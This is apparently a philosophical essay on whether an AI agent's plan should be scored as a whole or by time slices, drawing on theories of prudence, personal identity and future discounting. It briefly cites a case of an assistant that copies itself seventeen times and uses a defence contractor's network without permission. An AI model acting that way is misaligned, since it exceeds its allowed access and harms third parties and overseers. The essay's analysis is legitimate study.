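Most of the philosophy behind whole-plan scoring is about people's lives. The obvious way to apply it to machines is to say that an AI agent should weigh the parts of its plan as a prudent person weighs the parts of a life. A prudent person goes to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later, and an agent that migrates the database accepts a slow week to complete the move.

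Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, describes prudence as promoting one's own overall good with equal concern for every part of one's life. Equal concern doesn't require equal treatment. Parents who care equally about two children may spend more on the one with a disability, and a prudent person may put more money into the years when it will do the most good. A prudent person may also try to have their best years last, if an improving life is a better one. Prudence only rules out giving a benefit more or less weight merely because of when it comes.

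This definition of prudence limits what the analogy can establish, because it fits both someone who adds up the years with equal weights and someone who scores the life as a whole. The usual reasons for prudence also treat one person's life as the natural thing to judge, and it isn't obvious that those reasons apply to an agent's run.

### Whose good the score measures

Prudent people look after themselves, but the agent that migrates the database works for the company, and its score represents what the company wants. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma describes such systems as proxies that make decisions for people and that we judge by human standards.

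Equal concern for different times is still possible after this change, because we can have it for other people. Brink quotes Adam Smith, who imagined an impartial spectator watching a man give up present comfort for greater comfort later. The man's present and future look about equally near to the spectator, who doesn't feel the man's tiredness or appetites and so approves. An agent working for the company is in much the same position, since a slow Monday burdens the staff, not the agent.

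The permission to trade one time against another is harder to carry over to machines. The traditional defence of prudent sacrifice, which Brink accepts, is that the person who sacrifices also benefits. Robert Nozick argued that this is missing when one person loses so that another can gain. Finish costs the staff 5 units of use during the week and gives them a completed move worth 8. If the same people get both, they come out ahead. If temporary staff put up with the slow week and leave on Friday, the totals are still 13 and 10, but the people who lost the 5 units get nothing back. In both cases, it is irrelevant whether the *agent* lasts from Monday to Friday.

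This means a designer should look for valuable wholes in the lives and projects of the people the agent works for, but it doesn't favour scoring plans either as wholes or by slices. Jerry, the lawyer, could perhaps redeem his addiction by using what it taught him. An agent that wastes Monday on a faulty script and applies the lesson on Thursday has saved the company some trouble, but the score doesn't measure how well the agent's own life goes, so there is nothing for the lesson to redeem. The completed migration is still just as valuable, because its value never depended on the agent having a life.

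### Copies, resets and saved notes

The compensation argument works only if the same person bears the loss and gets the gain. Brink defends the person as the right unit by ruling out smaller ones. A momentary slice of a person doesn't last long enough to act, let alone to be compensated. Longer stretches overlap, so any moment belongs to indefinitely many of them, and nothing determines which stretch should gain overall. Many worthwhile projects also take longer than a slice. Brink compares the stretches to the strands of a rope, which we can pick out even though the rope is more salient.

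Software can split the rope. Suppose an agent works on the migration on Monday and Tuesday. On Tuesday night the company saves its complete state, along with a page of notes on what remains to be done, and shuts it down. On Wednesday the company starts three processes:

| Process | What it starts from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| North copy | The complete saved state | Updates the payroll software |
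| South copy | The complete saved state | Tests the backups at another office |
| Relief | A different model and the page of notes | Finishes the migration |

If memory decides which slices belong together, Monday and Tuesday belong equally with both copies. On the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, neither copy would be the original, because a later person is you only if nobody else at that time is psychologically continuous with you. The relief model shares no memories with Monday's agent beyond a page of notes. Yet anyone scoring the migration would group the relief model's work with Monday's and Tuesday's, since the state of the database on Friday depends on all five days. They wouldn't lower the score of 8 just because a different model finished the job, or include the payroll update just because the process that made it remembers Monday.

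The steps of a trajectory belong together because they are part of one task, not because one agent performs them. This favours scoring plans as wholes, for the reason Brink gives about projects: a migration takes five days, whoever does it. But the whole to be scored may include the work of several agents and leave out much of what each of them does.

Identity still matters for liability, which is a separate question from how good a plan was. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission, and it's unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen. They argue that the law must tie each action to a responsible human. They also argue that it must sort AI systems into lasting units with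 coherent goals, because a penalty that falls on the wrong unit won't deter the one that did the harm. Sorting by goals could produce different groups from sorting by memory, by putting the relief with Monday's agent and separating the two copies.

Perrier and Bennett (2025) measure continuity in AI agents directly in *Agent Identity Evals*. They give an agent a fact, such as an ID number, and ask for it several steps later. They also propose a persistence score, which compares the agent's descriptions of who it is and what it is trying to do across runs started at different times. The later runs may start from a saved memory or just from the same opening prompt, so a series of agents with no memories in common could get a perfect score. The score therefore measures similarity, which is arguably what an employer needs, but it doesn't establish that one agent has persisted. In their simulated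 conversations, the agents' descriptions drifted further from the original as the conversation went on.

An agent can also describe its commitments correctly and still fail to act on them. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a language model keeps no memory between calls. A stored instruction can affect the next action only if the surrounding software puts it into the model's input. They describe an agent whose input contains its name at one step, its role at the next and its constraint at the third, but never all three together. If the promise about the payroll records is in a memory file that the software doesn't load on Wednesday, the agent may break the promise that day and still recite it on Thursday.

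Continuity of this kind affects how good the plan is likely to be, whether or not it makes the agent one continuing thing. It is also a reason to check time slices, at least for monitoring, because engineers can check at each step whether the promise was in the input.

### Caring less about a later self

Parfit argued that it can be rational to care less about your distant future, because fewer memories, beliefs and character traits will connect your present self with it. Brink replies that near and distant selves are equally stages of one life. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, objects instead that discounting this way lets other people exploit you.

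The trouble arises because some connections fade faster than others. Suppose that half of what connects Alice to her later selves is memory, which fades by half each day, and the other half is character, which fades by a fifth each day. (Ahmed chose these rates to make the arithmetic clear, not to be realistic.) After one day, 65% of the connections remain, after two days 44.5%, and after three about 32%. If Alice weights her future well-being by these percentages, a unit on day two is worth 0.68 of a unit on day one, but a unit on day three is worth 0.72 of a unit on day two. Because the faster-fading connections disappear first, each further day of delay reduces the weight by a smaller proportion.

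Ahmed exaggerates the difference to show how it could leave Alice worse off. She expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, when both days are some way off, she values a Thursday unit at 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, so she gives up 20 on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. That leaves her with 40 and 90. On Tuesday, with Wednesday close, she values a Thursday unit at only 0.2 of a Wednesday unit, so she gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 on each day instead of the original 60. Ahmed concludes that Parfit's discounting is probably irrational.

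Pettigrew (2018) defends Parfit in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, arguing that Alice needn't discount the same way every day, because she may be more closely connected to tomorrow's self on the day her child is born than on an ordinary day. Pettigrew grants that a run of ordinary days would leave her open to exploitation, but denies that this makes her irrational, since anyone who changes their mind can be exploited. If you prefer a ticket for *Hamilton* in the morning and one for *In the Heights* in the afternoon, you may pay twice to end up with a ticket you could have had for nothing. But you have no reason to expect anyone to offer you exactly those trades, and no other preferences would serve you better in every choice you might face.

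This is a reasonable defence of Alice, who can't choose how fast her memories fade. It helps a designer less, because a designer chooses how an agent discounts and may run the agent thousands of times among people looking for a way to exploit it.

A designer usually has no reason to discount like this, because engineers can store an agent's goal as a line of text that is the same on day five as on day one. The table applies Ahmed's method to several kinds of connection and gives each unit's value as judged at the start.

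| What connects the agent to its later stages | Day-two unit, in day-one units | Day-three unit, in day-two units |
|---|---|---|
| Half memory (loses 50% a day), half character (loses 20%) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Half memory (loses 50% a day), half a stored goal | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| One kind of connection, losing 20% a day | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A stored goal alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the stored goal is the only connection that counts, there is no discounting. If the agent's fading memory of its work also counts, the discounts become uneven and Ahmed's objection applies again. Ahmed proves that the problem remains if one connection never fades but another does. Exploitation stops only when every connection fades at the same rate. Engineers could build an agent like that, but it's hard to see why they would want its concern for the database to fade at all.

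Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias*, describes a case where discounting for weak connection looks wrong even for people. Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that will suppress his memories and change his personality for a day. The operation takes one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. If weak connection justified heavy discounting, Jekyll would have reason to choose the two-hour operation, but Podgorski thinks he should clearly choose the shorter one. The case is even clearer for an agent. If restarting a server takes the staff one hour before the agent's nightly reset and two hours after it, the reset gives the agent no reason to wait.

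Retraining or a careless edit to the notes can change the agent's goals by Friday, but that doesn't make the company care less about Friday's database. It gives the company a reason to prevent the change or predict what the changed agent will do. Brink treats discounting for uncertainty as an application of equal concern, since a benefit that may never arrive is worth less whenever it is due. A designer who adds up slice scores can discount for that reason. Parfit's reason for discounting doesn't apply, which affects how much later slices should count but doesn't favour scoring plans either by slices or as wholes.

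### Being glad that it is over

People also care whether an experience is in the past or the future. In Parfit's hospital case, most would rather have had severe pain yesterday than face mild pain tomorrow. Philosophers call this *future bias*, and Podgorski thinks it would be bizarre for the patient to be indifferent to learning that the pain is still to come.

It is surprisingly hard to say what justifies the preference. We prefer pleasures to lie ahead even when we have no control over them, so our ability to control the future and not the past doesn't seem to explain it. Hardly any philosopher of time accepts another suggested justification, that the past is less real than the future. Podgorski also imagines a patient who could avoid a one-hour operation tomorrow by travelling back to the Middle Ages for a two-hour one. The longer operation would be in the world's past, but choosing it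 seems foolish because she would still have to go through it. The preference therefore seems to concern the order of a person's own experiences.

An agent's score has no obvious place for such a preference. For a company, a week with a two-hour outage on Monday is worse than a week with a one-hour outage on Wednesday, and this is still true on Tuesday, when the longer outage would be over and the shorter one still to come. The staff may be relieved when an outage is over, and the company can count their relief as part of how the week goes, but this doesn't make Monday's lost work matter less. Philosophers often assume that even in people the bias applies only to pleasures and pains, and not to achievements such as finishing a novel.

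If an agent has no future bias, scoring only the steps ahead needs some other justification. Additive scoring provides one, because past steps add the same amount to the score of every remaining option and so don't affect the comparison. The absence of future bias therefore favours neither whole-plan nor time-slice scoring, though it removes one possible reason for letting the agent forget its past steps.

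### One life and many runs

A person has one life to plan, while an engineer trains an agent to do well on average over many runs. This changes how much risk is sensible. Suppose a risky way of migrating a database has an even chance of working and is worth 12 if it works and 0 if it fails, while a safe way is worth 5. The risky way is worth 6 on average, but a company with one database may sensibly choose the safe one. A provider that carries out a thousand migrations can expect about 6,000 from the risky way and gets 5,000 from the safe one. If the runs succeed or fail independently, the chance that the risky way does worse overall is less than one in a million.

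Runs of the same model may not be independent, because they share its faults. If one fault determines whether all thousand migrations succeed, the provider gets either 12,000 or nothing. The provider is then in the same position as the company with one database, but with a thousand times as much at stake.

Thoma thinks designers face a dilemma. According to the summary in the Global Priorities Institute's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2020), people tend to treat small and large gambles inconsistently. The inconsistency violates expected utility theory, but the theory doesn't identify which attitude should change. How cautious an agent should be then depends on whether it acts for an individual user or for someone who could control all the agents' choices together, such as the developer or a regulator, and Thoma finds both answers undesirable. In LSE's *How should artificial agents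 make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma adds that the choice of perspective can matter even when no agent's choice affects the results of another's. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* draws a related distinction between an agent that acts as its user's proxy and one that is more like an off-the-shelf tool. It's natural to give a proxy the user's own attitude to risk.

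Caution can also prevent a plan's score from being a sum of daily scores. Suppose the company ranks its options by the expected square root of the week's total use. On Friday it can have 5 units for certain or an even chance of 12 or 0. If it has had no use all week, it prefers the certain 5, by 2.24 to 1.73. If it has already had 20 units, it prefers the gamble, by 5.06 to 5. Friday's choice depends on the earlier days, so separate daily scores can't represent it unless the state includes the running total. A provider with many independent runs has little need for such caution and can use the plain average of the totals. Having many runs instead of one life therefore favours scoring by slices for the provider, but a company with one database has a reason to score its week as a whole.

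### Reasons that need no continuing agent

Some arguments about planning do not depend on personal identity. An agent with a fixed scoring rule and a record of the past sticks to its best plan, and the plan is still followed if a different agent chooses at each step. For example, an agent that takes over on Wednesday with the same rule and a full record of Monday and Tuesday will rank the remaining options just as Monday's agent did. This argument favours neither whole-plan nor time-slice scoring, since the fixed rule may or may not add up scores for each time slice.

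Future Dominance doesn't need a continuing agent either, and is just as plausible for five agents working in turn as for one. It supports scoring by time slices when the slice scores include everything that matters. The advice to ignore sunk costs also works without a continuing agent, since a replacement agent can ignore money that Monday's agent spent.

Brian Hedden's *Time-slice rationality* argues that identity over time has no special importance for rationality, even in people. On his view, when we judge whether time slices are rational, the relationship between two slices of one person is not importantly different from the relationship between slices of two people. He is motivated partly by puzzle cases in which it's hard to say who is the same person as whom, since what it is rational for you to do now shouldn't depend on the answer. If Hedden is right, the three processes on Wednesday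 are less unusual than they look, because your own relation to yourself tomorrow raises the same questions.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Reasons without Persons*, Hedden's book on time-slice rationality, objects that pursuing a goal takes time. To finish a degree, for example, you have to choose a subject and stay committed to it. This objection is serious for people, whose resolve fades, but less so for AI agents, because engineers can give each time slice the same scoring rule and a good record of earlier steps, which may be all the commitment a long task requires.

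Hedden's view favours neither whole-plan scores nor slice scores, because it concerns who has to meet the demands of rationality, not what makes a plan good. A time slice on Tuesday can rationally choose the plan whose complete trajectory is best, including goods that belong to no particular day.

*Prudence and Perdurance* also starts from temporal parts, but tries to defend prudence. It treats a person as a series of stages and argues that reasons for action belong to short-lived stages that last long enough to deliberate. Critics say that such a stage has no special reason to care about later ones, because it isn't identical to them. Jeremy at 13, for example, may not care at all what happens to Jeremy at 89. *Prudence and Perdurance* answers that a stage's own desires, perhaps including those it would have on better reflection, can require it to promote at least some of the well-being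 of every later stage.

Reasons based on desires or goals suit machines better than reasons based on identity, whether or not they work for Jeremy. Monday's agent has the goal of getting the migration finished, so it has a reason to leave clear notes for whatever process will finish it, even a different model. But it has that reason only while the goals match. If the company plans to give Wednesday's agent a new task, good notes may do nothing for Monday's goal, and helping the successor could even work against it. A designer who still wants the notes has to reward them directly. A slice score for Tuesday is enough to do this, because the notes are in a file by Tuesday night.
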